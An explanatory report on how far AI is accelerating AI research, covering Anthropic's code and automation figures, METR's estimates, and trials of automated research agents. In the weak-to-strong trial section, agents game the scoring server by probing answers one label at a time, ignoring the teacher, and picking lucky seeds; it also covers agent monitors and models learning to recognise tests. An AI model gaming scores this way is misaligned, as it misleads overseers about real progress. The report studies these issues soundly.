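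The 80% figure probably understates Claude's share even of production code. Engineers now merge eight times as much code as in 2024, so the remaining 20% would be 1.6 times everything they merged then. They are unlikely to be writing more by hand than they did in 2024, and if they aren't, at least 88% of the code must come from Claude or other software. Anthropic says that its records miss some of Claude's code, and that the remainder includes code generated automatically by other software.

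These figures don't show how much work people still do on each change. Engineers direct Claude and review what it writes, but they have handed part of the reviewing to an automated Claude reviewer, which now reads every proposed change before it can merge. Anthropic tested this reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. Human engineers had missed those bugs. The test doesn't show how many false alarms engineers would have had to read.

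Anthropic warns that lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer overseeing the work estimated that a person would have needed four years, or about ten hours per fix. The fixes were clearly worth having, but Anthropic gives them as an example of work that wouldn't have happened without Claude, so counting them as four years of saved labour would exaggerate their value.

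### What eight times the code implies for research

Kwa argues that the volume of code can still be used to estimate value uplift. He starts from a standard economic formula, where Y is the value of a researcher's work, β is the share of her time she spent coding before AI, and the two quantities are how much code and how much other work she produces:

Y = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

If she produces M times as much code and the same amount of everything else, her value uplift is M^β. Kwa sets β at one half, roughly the median of the values that people he asked found reasonable. Producing eight times as much code then gives an uplift of √8, or about 2.83.

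Kwa is quite uncertain about β, and the result depends heavily on it. If researchers spent a third of their time coding, the uplift would be 2. The researcher who tests whether models cheat spends 14 of her 40 hours (35%) building, so her uplift would be about 2.07.

The formula also assumes that extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work, as when a researcher runs more experiments because she hasn't had time to choose between them. Economists measure how easily one kind of work replaces another with the elasticity of substitution (σ), which is 1 in this formula. Kwa tries other values and works out what would have to be true for people to produce eight times as much code.

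| σ | How many times faster people code | Share of time spent coding with AI | Value uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (code replaces other work poorly) | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 (code replaces other work well) | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

When σ is low, people have little use for more code and move their time to other work. They could produce eight times as much code only if AI made coding more than 20 times as fast, which would free a lot of time for everything else. When σ is high, they spend most of their time coding, so a smaller gain in speed is enough. The uplift is nearly the same in both cases. This is partly luck, because σ has almost no effect when code output grows by a factor close to e², or about 7.4.

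If code couldn't replace other work at all, someone who used to spend half her time coding could at most double her useful output, however fast the agent was. Kwa rules this case out because people merged eight times as much code. A commenter on Kwa's post pointed out that this step assumes people divide their time to best advance research, which may be the same as assuming that no code goes to waste. This assumption is probably the weakest part of the argument, because an agent can produce unnecessary code with very little human time, so the amount of code can grow a lot even when other work is the bottleneck.

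Kwa considers several ways the estimate could be too high. One is that AI may speed up low-stakes code much more than high-stakes code. When he allows for this, the uplift falls to between 2.33 and 2.66.

Code written with AI may also use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's early 2025 trial, ten developers completed tasks both with and without AI, and they wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when AI was allowed. Dividing the eightfold increase by a middle value of 1.83 reduces it to about 4.4-fold. Also allowing for low-stakes code puts the uplift between 1.84 and 2.08.

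Kwa doubts that longer code explains much of the increase, because most of the growth came after the end of 2025, when AI was already writing most of the code, and newer models don't seem to be much wordier than older ones. Code per person was 2.5 times its old level at the end of 2025, 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the one after. He acknowledges that code could still become bloated if researchers no longer had time to read it.

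His colleague Nate Rush finds a twofold uplift plausible for a single researcher but thinks Kwa relies too much on one measure. If AI code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be and about half of it has almost no value, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5-fold, and Kwa's formula gives an uplift of about 1.6. Rush also questions which people the average covers. Anthropic divides the code by the number of people who have contributed any in the past twelve months, so the average would rise if occasional contributors stopped. Kwa thinks this is unlikely to have mattered much.

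The estimate could also be too low, because it assumes that AI helps only with code. If AI made the rest of a researcher's work 1.3 times as fast, the uplift would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5 from coding agents alone. An uplift nearer 2 seems just as plausible, since some extra length and wasted code are both likely, and their effects multiply.

### Success on open-ended tasks

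Anthropic sorts Claude Code sessions into trivial tasks, routine tasks, substantial tasks and open-ended problems. A Claude model judges each session, counting it as successful if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months.

In one of these tasks, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little else. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging flag responsible, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the usual two or three days.

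The engineer didn't know the cause in advance but could easily tell when Claude had found it, because the crashes could be switched on and off. Many open-ended research tasks don't have such a check, so the judge may count unnoticed mistakes as successes, as OpenAI's judge could. The 76% would also be most impressive on these tasks.

The tasks people give Claude may also have changed, which Anthropic warns can move the success rate in the short term. But if staff gave Claude harder problems as it improved, that would have lowered the rate, so a rise of 50 points probably reflects a real improvement.

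The 76% for open-ended problems isn't comparable with OpenAI's 35% for agents working alone on four-to-eight-hour tasks, because an open-ended problem can take only twenty minutes. The judges and the work also differed.

### Choosing the next step

Claude does very well once someone has set the goal and decided how to measure success. Anthropic asks each new Claude model to make a small training program run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic cautions that the speedup depends on how inefficient the original program was, so the comparison with people and earlier models is more informative than the number alone.

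It is harder to measure whether a model knows what to try next. Anthropic attempted this with real Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026, in which its researchers were investigating problems such as why a training run kept crashing or why a model scored badly on a benchmark. The comparison had four steps:

1. Find a moment when the researcher took a detour, meaning a direction that led the session off course before it recovered. Anthropic found 129.
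2. Show a model only the work from before the detour and ask what it would do next.
3. Give the model's suggestion and the researcher's actual choice to a separate Claude that can see how the session ended.
4. Have that Claude judge which next step was better.

Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time. Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026.

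Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, so the result doesn't mean that Mythos Preview has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers. Suppose a researcher chooses a good next step 80% of the time and a model does so only 60% of the time. If Anthropic compares them only where the researcher chose badly, and the model does as well there as anywhere else, the model will win 60% of the comparisons despite choosing worse overall.

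Anthropic makes the same point and says the comparison isn't like for like. It also repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next step had been strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

The two results can be combined in a rough calculation. If detours make up a share d of all decisions and the rest are strong choices, the model wins this often:

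0.64 × d + 0.20 × (1 − d)

If 20% of decisions are detours, the model wins about 29% of the time. It would win half the time only if 68% of decisions were detours. The calculation ignores decisions that were neither strong nor bad, and the 20% figure isn't specific to Mythos Preview. Still, researchers at Anthropic probably don't take detours in two-thirds of their decisions.

The judge also has access to the outcome, so it could rate the model's suggestion higher simply because it differs from the researcher's direction, which failed. Nobody tried the model's suggestion, and it might have failed too. Some detours may also have been reasonable choices that happened to fail.

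The improvement from 51% to 64%, about 17 more wins out of 129, is better evidence because both models were tested on the same moments against the same human choices. With so few moments, chance alone could shift each percentage by eight or nine points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

Even a model that is good at spotting detours may be hard to use, because a researcher doesn't know when she is on one. If she followed the model every time it disagreed with her, she would avoid some detours but also give up many strong choices. She could instead treat its suggestion as a reason to look again, which would take little time if she can quickly see whether the suggestion makes sense.

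All of these moments came after someone had decided what to investigate, so the test covers judgment about when to abandon a bad approach, but not about which problems matter.

### The R&D Automation Index

Anthropic's code counts leave out work that isn't code, and its session records cover only what people do with Claude Code. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, is meant to cover AI research and development as a whole and presents a prototype called the R&D Automation Index.

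IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic measured Claude's role in its AI research and development. The company took about 15,000 model-development tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026. It grouped them into 542 categories at different levels of detail, with 378 at the most detailed. Claude then researched how people carry out each kind of work and how much AI they use for it, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation.

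The levels come from Epoch AI's scale of 0 to 5. The table gives the shares for August, based on the figures in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*

| Level | What AI does | Share of AI R&D work |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 to AL2 | Nothing, or it helps while a person leads | Under 10% |
| AL3, "collaborates" | Large parts of a task under close human direction | 64–74% |
| AL4, "leads" | Most of a task from a high-level request, while a person supervises | 26% |
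| AL5, fully autonomous | The whole task, with no person involved | None |

In February, Claude led less than 1% of the work. Even when Claude leads a task, a person makes the request and supervises. Claude could lead every task in the hypothetical experiment on cheating without having any say in whether the experiment was worth doing.

No work was at AL5, even though people in Anthropic's staff survey a year earlier said they could fully delegate up to a fifth of their work. AL5 is a much stricter standard than full delegation in that survey. According to Mint, an AI system at that level would find a problem, decide what needed doing, develop and test a solution, and put it into use without a person. A throwaway script that someone requests and accepts after a glance wouldn't qualify.

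The rise from under 1% to 26% may also exaggerate how suddenly Claude's role changed. If Claude did slightly less than half of the work on a quarter of all tasks in February, a small improvement to slightly more than half could move all of those tasks from "collaborates" to "leads". Large improvements on other tasks might not show up if those tasks stayed within the same level.

The share of work Claude leads also depends on the weight given to each phase. If Claude led building and running the invented experiment, it would lead 45% of the work by hours, but only a third if the six phases counted equally. Choosing the question would make up 7.5% of the work by hours and 17% with equal weighting.

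Relying on written records may also bias the index towards AI. Like OpenAI's token counts, these records can miss decisions people make in conversation. They include tasks that people took on only because Claude made them easy, and Claude is more likely to lead those tasks.

Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that a Claude model made the ratings, and that Anthropic concedes using AI to evaluate AI's work carries risks. The article also reports that companies have no standard method for measuring this, so another company's 26% could mean something quite different. People who do the work could check the ratings by rating a random sample of the tasks themselves.

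The amount of supervision behind the word "leads" is also unclear. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked actions before the agents took them and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these reached a person. But these systems look for dangerous behaviour, so whoever gave an agent its task has to notice research mistakes, such as a misread graph.

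Anthropic reported that during a week in July, safety work used about 6% of the computing power for AI R&D, but about 12% of the computing power for R&D that AI was driving. Safety researchers may delegate more to AI than their colleagues do. The difference could also arise because people still direct the largest training runs, which are mostly not safety work. Anthropic calls both figures conservative and notes that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on computing power.

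### How the pace of progress can rise less than the amount of delegated work

Anthropic's estimates of how much AI speeds up the improvement of its models are much lower than the several-fold increase one might expect if Claude writes nearly all of the company's code and leads a quarter of its research and development. In the April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic put the acceleration "well short" of a sustained doubling and said it was concentrated in engineering rather than research judgment. The card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. That lower bound is consistent with a doubling but doesn't establish one.

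Each researcher could still gain a lot under these estimates, because progress also depends on compute. In the formula Redwood Research used, Kwa's uplift of 2.83 for researchers makes research only 1.77 times as fast, and overall progress about 1.5 times as fast. Doubling the speed of research would require an uplift of about 3.5, and Kwa thinks AI would have to do more than 90% of the coding work to reach that.

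METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's independent estimate that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that this figure is higher than the 1.7 in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 partly because METR included models that Anthropic hasn't released.

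METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though it is very unsure of this number. If progress became 1.9 times as fast, AI would account for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast, short of doubling it. METR also starts its comparison from a period when staff were already using AI, while Kwa compares today's researchers with people working before coding agents.

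The true figure could easily be above or below 2. METR's overall estimate, which allows for problems with the benchmark index, ranges from 1.3 to 3. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate how much the models have improved at other work. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow. On the other hand, METR reviewed the risk report Anthropic published in August and concluded that it understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*

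Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic removed from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of this evidence is ambiguous, and that Anthropic's own researchers are also unsure how to interpret it.

The staff METR spoke to said that research at Anthropic advances mainly through AI-assisted work rather than fully autonomous AI contributions, though METR saw signs that this may soon change. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a post in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarized METR's view that AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training models.

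## Trials that gave agents a whole research project

In three trials in 2026, people set a research question and then left most of the work to agents. In April, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents look for better ways to train a strong model with a weak one as its teacher (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). In July, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues asked agents to write their own papers on the questions behind two unpublished papers (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*). In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents train ten kinds of misbehaviour out of small models (*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*).

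| Step | Weak teacher (April) | Unpublished papers (July) | Ten alignment failures (August) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the question | People | The original authors | People |
| Set the measure of success | People | People, who asked for a paper worthy of a top conference | People |
| Designed the experiments | Agents, from vague starting points that people gave them | Agents | Agents |
| Ran them | Agents | Agents | Agents, with a separate program doing the scoring |
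| Interpreted the results | Agents during the run, people afterwards | Agents | Agents during the run, people afterwards |
| Judged their worth | An automatic score, with people disqualifying cheats | The original authors | Automatic scores, with AI monitors looking for cheats |

Agents designed and ran the experiments in all three trials. In the April and August trials, a program scored their work, and they beat the human comparison. In the July trial, experts read the agents' two papers and rejected both.

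### A weak teacher and a strong student

People may one day have to supervise AI systems that are more capable than they are. Researchers study a small version of this problem by using a weak model to train a strong one. In the April trial's main task, the models had to pick the better of two chatbot replies. The weak model labelled the training examples, sometimes wrongly, and the strong model learned from those labels. A good training method lets the strong model outperform the weak one instead of copying its mistakes.

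Wen and colleagues measured this with the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (S − W) ÷ (C − W)

W is the weak teacher's accuracy, S is the student's accuracy after learning from that teacher, and C is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the strong model would reach 80% with correct labels, a student that reaches 64.6% has recovered 23% of the gap, and one that reaches 79.4% has recovered 97%.

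Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days. Each copy proposed its own ideas and tested them in a separate workspace, sent its predictions to a server for scoring, and posted its findings on a forum the others could read. The agents worked for 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

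The conditions of the comparison favoured the agents. If the two researchers worked eight-hour days, they spent 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' time. They were tuning known methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. The agents could also submit as many predictions as they liked, so they were partly tuning their methods to the test. But their best method also worked on other datasets, scoring 0.94 on maths problems and 0.47 on coding problems, about double the human result on coding.

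People made one small contribution to the agents' ideas by giving each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or changing how much weight each training example gets. Without these starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and reached only about three times the human score, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). More detailed instructions hurt the agents' performance. Agents given a fixed workflow rushed into full experiments, whereas agents without one first ran small tests of an idea.

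### Cheating, and a failed transfer

The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. One noticed that the most common answer to each maths problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher. On the coding problems, agents ran the programs to see which ones worked. Agents also trained a model from many random starting points and kept the luckiest result.

In the most elaborate trick, agents used the scoring server to find correct answers for the test examples they were least sure about. An agent changed its prediction for only one example and checked the score. If the score rose, the new prediction was right.

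Wen and colleagues hadn't predicted any of these tricks, and when they changed the set-up to block them, the agents found new ones. Some tricks worked on the harder maths and coding problems set aside to test whether a method generalizes, so a good result there wasn't proof of honest work. Anthropic says people detected and disqualified these entries, which required checking how the agents got their scores.

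The researchers then tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training systems. It improved the result by half a point, which could easily be chance. The test covered only this one method, though The Decoder's headline said the results had "vanished in production". Anthropic's summary calls it the agents' most effective method, but the one described in the technical report had scored 0.78, well below the record. Wen and colleagues suspect that the method failed because their way of getting the model's preferences was too simple. They also say that agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they work with.

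### Ten alignment failures

Chen and colleagues made it harder for the agents to cheat. For each of ten failures, including deception, flattery and obeying instructions hidden in a document, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 searched for a training method that would reduce it. They read a shared survey of the literature, wrote a short paper on each method before seeing any results, and submitted their code to a monitoring model for approval. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one graphics chip. The agents never saw the test questions, and the evaluator disqualified any method that made the model significantly worse at maths, general knowledge or following instructions.

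The score resembles the PGR but uses perfect performance as the upper limit. A model that improves from 40% to 70% on a safety benchmark has closed half of the gap to 100%. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of this fraction across three to five benchmarks, so a weak result on any one of them lowered the score sharply. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third has a geometric mean of 40%, compared with an ordinary average of 57%.

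Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents hadn't worked on. The methods the researchers selected for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times the size of the originals.

For comparison, 28 researchers proposed 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. Each had worked on AI safety for at least a year, had written about at least one of the ten failures, and could spend up to eight hours on an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

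Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers submitted their ideas once and couldn't revise them after seeing a score. The agents' result is also the best of about 150 attempts, some of which were lucky. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error of about three points, the highest score would be about eight points too high. Chen and colleagues add that stronger researchers, with more time and better incentives, might have done better.

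In the deception result, the agents' lead over people depends heavily on which human proposals are used for comparison. Anthropic reports that agents closed 85% of the gap and people 20%, but the 20% is the average of six people's proposals. It also says that the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human proposal. That would put the best human proposal at roughly 60–70%, so people also do much better when only their best attempt is counted.

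Chen and colleagues conclude more narrowly that people could choose or build the benchmarks, agents could search for promising methods, and people could then refine what the agents find. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting training, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

Agents did about as well in 30 runs that began with a human idea as in 30 where they chose their own direction. This suggests that agents may not need experienced researchers to choose the first method to try. But the comparison gives little evidence of whether they need people to choose what to work on, because people had picked the failures and benchmarks for all 60 runs.

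The agents mostly refined known methods. Nearly all (98%) of their proposals for reducing flattery had the model learn from its own non-flattering answers, which builds on a published technique. The researchers checked all 1,601 methods and found cheating in 39. In 26 of those, the agent had resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance.

In a test closer to production, Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours looking for training data that would improve an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model closed 65% of the gap on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model. This is more encouraging than April's half a point, but Sonnet 5 was working directly to improve the score on that audit. Chen and colleagues caution that the result doesn't apply to alignment as a whole.

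### Two papers that their reviewers rejected

Kirgis and colleagues wanted a harder test, with questions whose answers no program could score. They asked researchers who had just finished a paper to give an agent its central question, without hinting at promising approaches, and then review what the agent wrote. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents couldn't look up the answers.

For each of two research questions, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI models, and a separate budget for graphics chips. The first question was whether a language model's personality can be broken down into traits that people can measure and control by changing the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training). The second was how to build a detector that warns when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become less accurate on new data. People stepped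 in to fix a software bug, extend the deadline by a day, and ask for a more readable draft.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, fixed problems with the machines and ran hundreds of experiments. The original authors were impressed by this work and said the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas, but they rejected both papers.

| | Personality traits | Accuracy detector |
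|---|---|---|
| Score | 2 out of 6, "Reject" | 1 out of 6, "Strong Reject" |
| Data | Five hand-picked traits and small training sets, with little justification for either | Too few real datasets, and much weaker results on those than on artificial ones |
| Measure or comparison | A word count that could exaggerate how well the method worked | The agent's own version of an earlier method, although the original code was public |
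| Conclusion | No clear use, since the method did no better than an existing one in a fair comparison | A few signals from inside the model failed, so the agent concluded that none could work |
| Originality | A new approach, though mostly built on earlier work | Its recommended detector closely resembled published ones |
| Writing | Dense and so hedged that it hid what the agent had done | Full of irrelevant engineering details |

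The agent trained a model on cheerful text, then measured cheerfulness largely by counting cheerful words. A model that had only picked up some vocabulary would get a high score, so the experiment was competent but did not answer its question. David Africa, who reviewed this paper, called the choices "bizarre" and thought the agent had made them after the fact. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the other paper, called its main conclusion "a huge leap".

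So the failures were in designing the experiments and interpreting the results, not in building or running them. The initial ideas weren't the main problem either. The agents gave up on good ideas after small, weak tests and had nothing better to replace them. The agent studying personality had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and never tried a new one, although it had 110 hours left before its original deadline.

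The agents asked an AI reviewer to judge their drafts about 15 times, and it never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, but listed the most serious ones alongside minor complaints. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both agents finished with more than half of their budget for AI models unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software. GPT-5.6 Sol found a real dataset but otherwise failed in much the same way, so the problem wasn't specific to Claude or the software around it.

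Two questions are too few to show how often agents would fail at research like this. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and may have preferred their own solutions. The agents also had to submit a paper, even when an honest researcher might have said there was nothing worth publishing yet. Some of the study's organizers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, and they acknowledge that this could have affected the design. But several of the faults, such as concluding from a few failures that success is impossible, don't depend on the reviewers' preferences.

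*Into the Unknown* (Kim and colleagues, 2026) asks agents to carry out a research direction suggested by an original paper's author. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) reports that nine agents produced 135 papers in the physical and computational sciences, and that none met all the requirements. Only 21 passed the checks on research integrity, such as whether the numbers matched the recorded results and the code matched the described method. The grading was strict, since failing one requirement meant failing a whole set of checks, and the judge was a model rather than a group of experts.

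### Why a score makes such a difference

An agent with mediocre judgment can succeed if it gets a score for each idea. In the August trial, an agent could learn from the score that an idea was bad after half an hour of training. It could be wrong a hundred times and still end up with a good method. As in the argument Africa cites, many attempts can partly make up for a lack of research taste, at least when ideas are easy to test and the score measures what people care about.

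The agents writing papers had no such number. The AI reviewer graded their drafts, but it kept giving them a reject or "weak reject", so the agents could hardly tell whether their latest change had helped. To improve, they needed research judgment to decide which criticism mattered most and whether to start again.

The trials also set different standards. The agents in April and August had to beat either tuned versions of old methods or ideas that nobody had been able to revise, while the July agents had to satisfy experts at the level of a top conference. A refined version of a published technique can do very well on a safety benchmark and still be too unoriginal for a conference, so some of the contrast comes from what the agents were asked to do. A fairer test would give agents the same question with and without a score, and have the same experts judge the results.

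### Can people make more alignment problems scorable?

If agents do well whenever their work can be scored, researchers could create more ways to score it. Wen and colleagues think the main bottleneck in alignment research is shifting from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations. Chen and colleagues suggest building a tool that turns a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a realistic test, which agents could then work on.

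Anthropic's more ambitious proposal depends on agents finding a method that lets weak models teach strong ones across many subjects. Researchers could then use that method to train agents to judge work that is hard to score, such as Claude's plan for a research project. The method would have to transfer much better than the one tried on Sonnet 4.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that creating the score is one of the hard parts. Researchers can't safely give an advanced AI system the chance to cause serious harm to see whether it would, so they have to measure something else, such as honesty in a test, and then judge what this shows about the system's behaviour when the stakes are real. There is no clear test of whether that judgment is right, and people may get it wrong in consistent ways.

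This could happen in the invented experiment on cheating. Suppose the researcher tells an agent to reduce how often the model claims to have checked files it never opened. The agent finds a training method that cuts the rate in her tests from 9% to 1%. The model may have become more honest or better at recognizing her tests. In the second case, the model has become more dangerous despite its better score, and more attempts by the agent would only make the problem worse.

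Adding more tests helps less than it seems to if they share a weakness. If two tests each miss a dangerous model 10% of the time, independently of each other, both will miss it only 1% of the time. But if both miss it for the same reason, such as the tests looking artificial, the figure stays at 10%. This is one way that correct individual results could still lead to the mistaken safety assessments Bowkis and colleagues warn about.

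Their objection is weaker for failures that people can observe directly, such as a model obeying an instruction hidden in a web page. A method that stops this across many kinds of attack is useful. But agents could work on the ten failures in August only because researchers had already built tests for them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some failures are too new or too rare to have a benchmark, which leaves agents with no score to improve.

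Agents might eventually build the tests as well. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 to create benchmarks of AI systems' research skills and revise them over ten rounds. A good benchmark should be hard for current models but fair. When the agent worked alone and chose its own subject, Claude Opus 5 scored 98 out of 100 on the resulting benchmark, which left almost no room to measure improvement. People made the benchmarks harder by giving the agent more direction.

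| What the benchmark tests | Opus 5's score after one sentence of direction | Opus 5's score after detailed direction |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a reply to a reviewer resolves the criticism | 83.1 | 65.9 |
| Avoiding research ideas that have already failed | 90.7 | 84.4 |

The detailed instructions also came with source material that people had selected, so the instructions may not explain all of the improvement. AI judges caught some serious flaws, including a benchmark whose files revealed the answers, but they ran on the same model that had built the benchmarks and may have missed the same problems it did. Li and colleagues conclude that people are still needed, mainly to decide what to measure and how, though they expect this to change as models improve. Their benchmarks tested research skills, so the result may not apply to tests of alignment.

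## Whether delegated work shows up in finished output

An agent can do its part of a project very quickly without the project finishing much sooner. Suppose coding takes 30 hours of a 100-hour project, and AI makes it five times faster. The coding then takes six hours and the project takes 76, so the project goes about 1.3 times as fast. By Amdahl's law, even instant coding would make it only about 1.4 times as fast. The gain is smaller when coding is a smaller share of the project.

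| Coding's share of the work before AI | Project speed if coding is 5 times faster | Project speed if coding is instant | Coding's share after the fivefold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.67 | 2.00 | 17% |
| 30% | 1.32 | 1.43 | 8% |
| 10% | 1.09 | 1.11 | 2% |

Coding also takes up a smaller share of total time as it gets faster, so each further speedup saves less. In the 100-hour project, a second fivefold speedup in coding would cut the total only from 76 hours to about 71.

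This assumes the other 70 hours stay the same. AI may shorten some of that work, but someone also has to check what the agent wrote. If reviewing and repairing its work added 24 hours, the project would take 100 hours again.

A team that runs several projects at once can finish more of them even if no single project gets faster, but its slowest step limits how many. At software companies, that step is often code review.

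### A company that doubled its code changes

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the work of 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

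AI probably didn't cause all of this increase. He and colleagues estimated a gain of 1.46 times when they compared developers' output with their own earlier output and with their coworkers' output in the same month. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and most of the rest of the gain came as developers used it more. Two other methods gave average gains of about 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero. He and colleagues think those methods understate a gain that grows with use.

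The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so the developers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. Starting to use AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022. In older ones the increase was only 12%, which could easily be due to chance. This fits METR's early 2025 trial, in which AI slowed developers down on large, mature projects.

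Pull requests across the company grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The table shows roughly how review changed for every 100 pull requests the company used to produce.

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed by a person who left a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Reviewed by an automated AI reviewer | 19 | 260 |

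People reviewed more in total, but most of the additional reviews were approvals without comment. The number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to 99. Pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging. Human review couldn't keep up, so the company relied more and more on automated reviewers.

There was no sign of a sudden drop in quality. Developers didn't undo a larger share of their changes, and most pull requests still got merged. But these measures miss bugs that nobody has found, and a high merge rate is less reassuring when reviewers have become more lenient. The researchers also regard the gain as an upper bound for the industry, because this company didn't limit spending on AI tools and had many new repositories.

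Review also seems limited elsewhere. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that 61% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular repositories had no recorded review, though maintainers may have read some without leaving a comment. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) found that people write fewer review comments per line in leading open-source AI projects as the amount of code grows. That ratio would also fall if AI used more lines to do the same thing, so the decline is weak evidence that people pay less attention.

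### From lines of code to releases

Merged code still isn't a finished product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

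| What they counted | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Releases also rose much less than code output for each kind of tool examined separately. Agents that work alongside the developer raised lines of code by 741% and releases by 20%, while autocomplete raised lines of code by 228% and releases by 10%.

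Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human work. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that more code is a poor replacement for the human work that follows. For a single stage that gives equal weight to both, the formula would be:

Output = (½ × code^−3 + ½ × human work^−3)^(−1/3)

With 2.8 times as much code and the same human work, output rises by 24%. Even unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. But if AI also made the human work 1.5 times as productive, 2.8 times as much code would raise output by 80%. The equal weights are only illustrative, but they show why a modest improvement in reviewing or testing can raise output more than another large improvement in coding.

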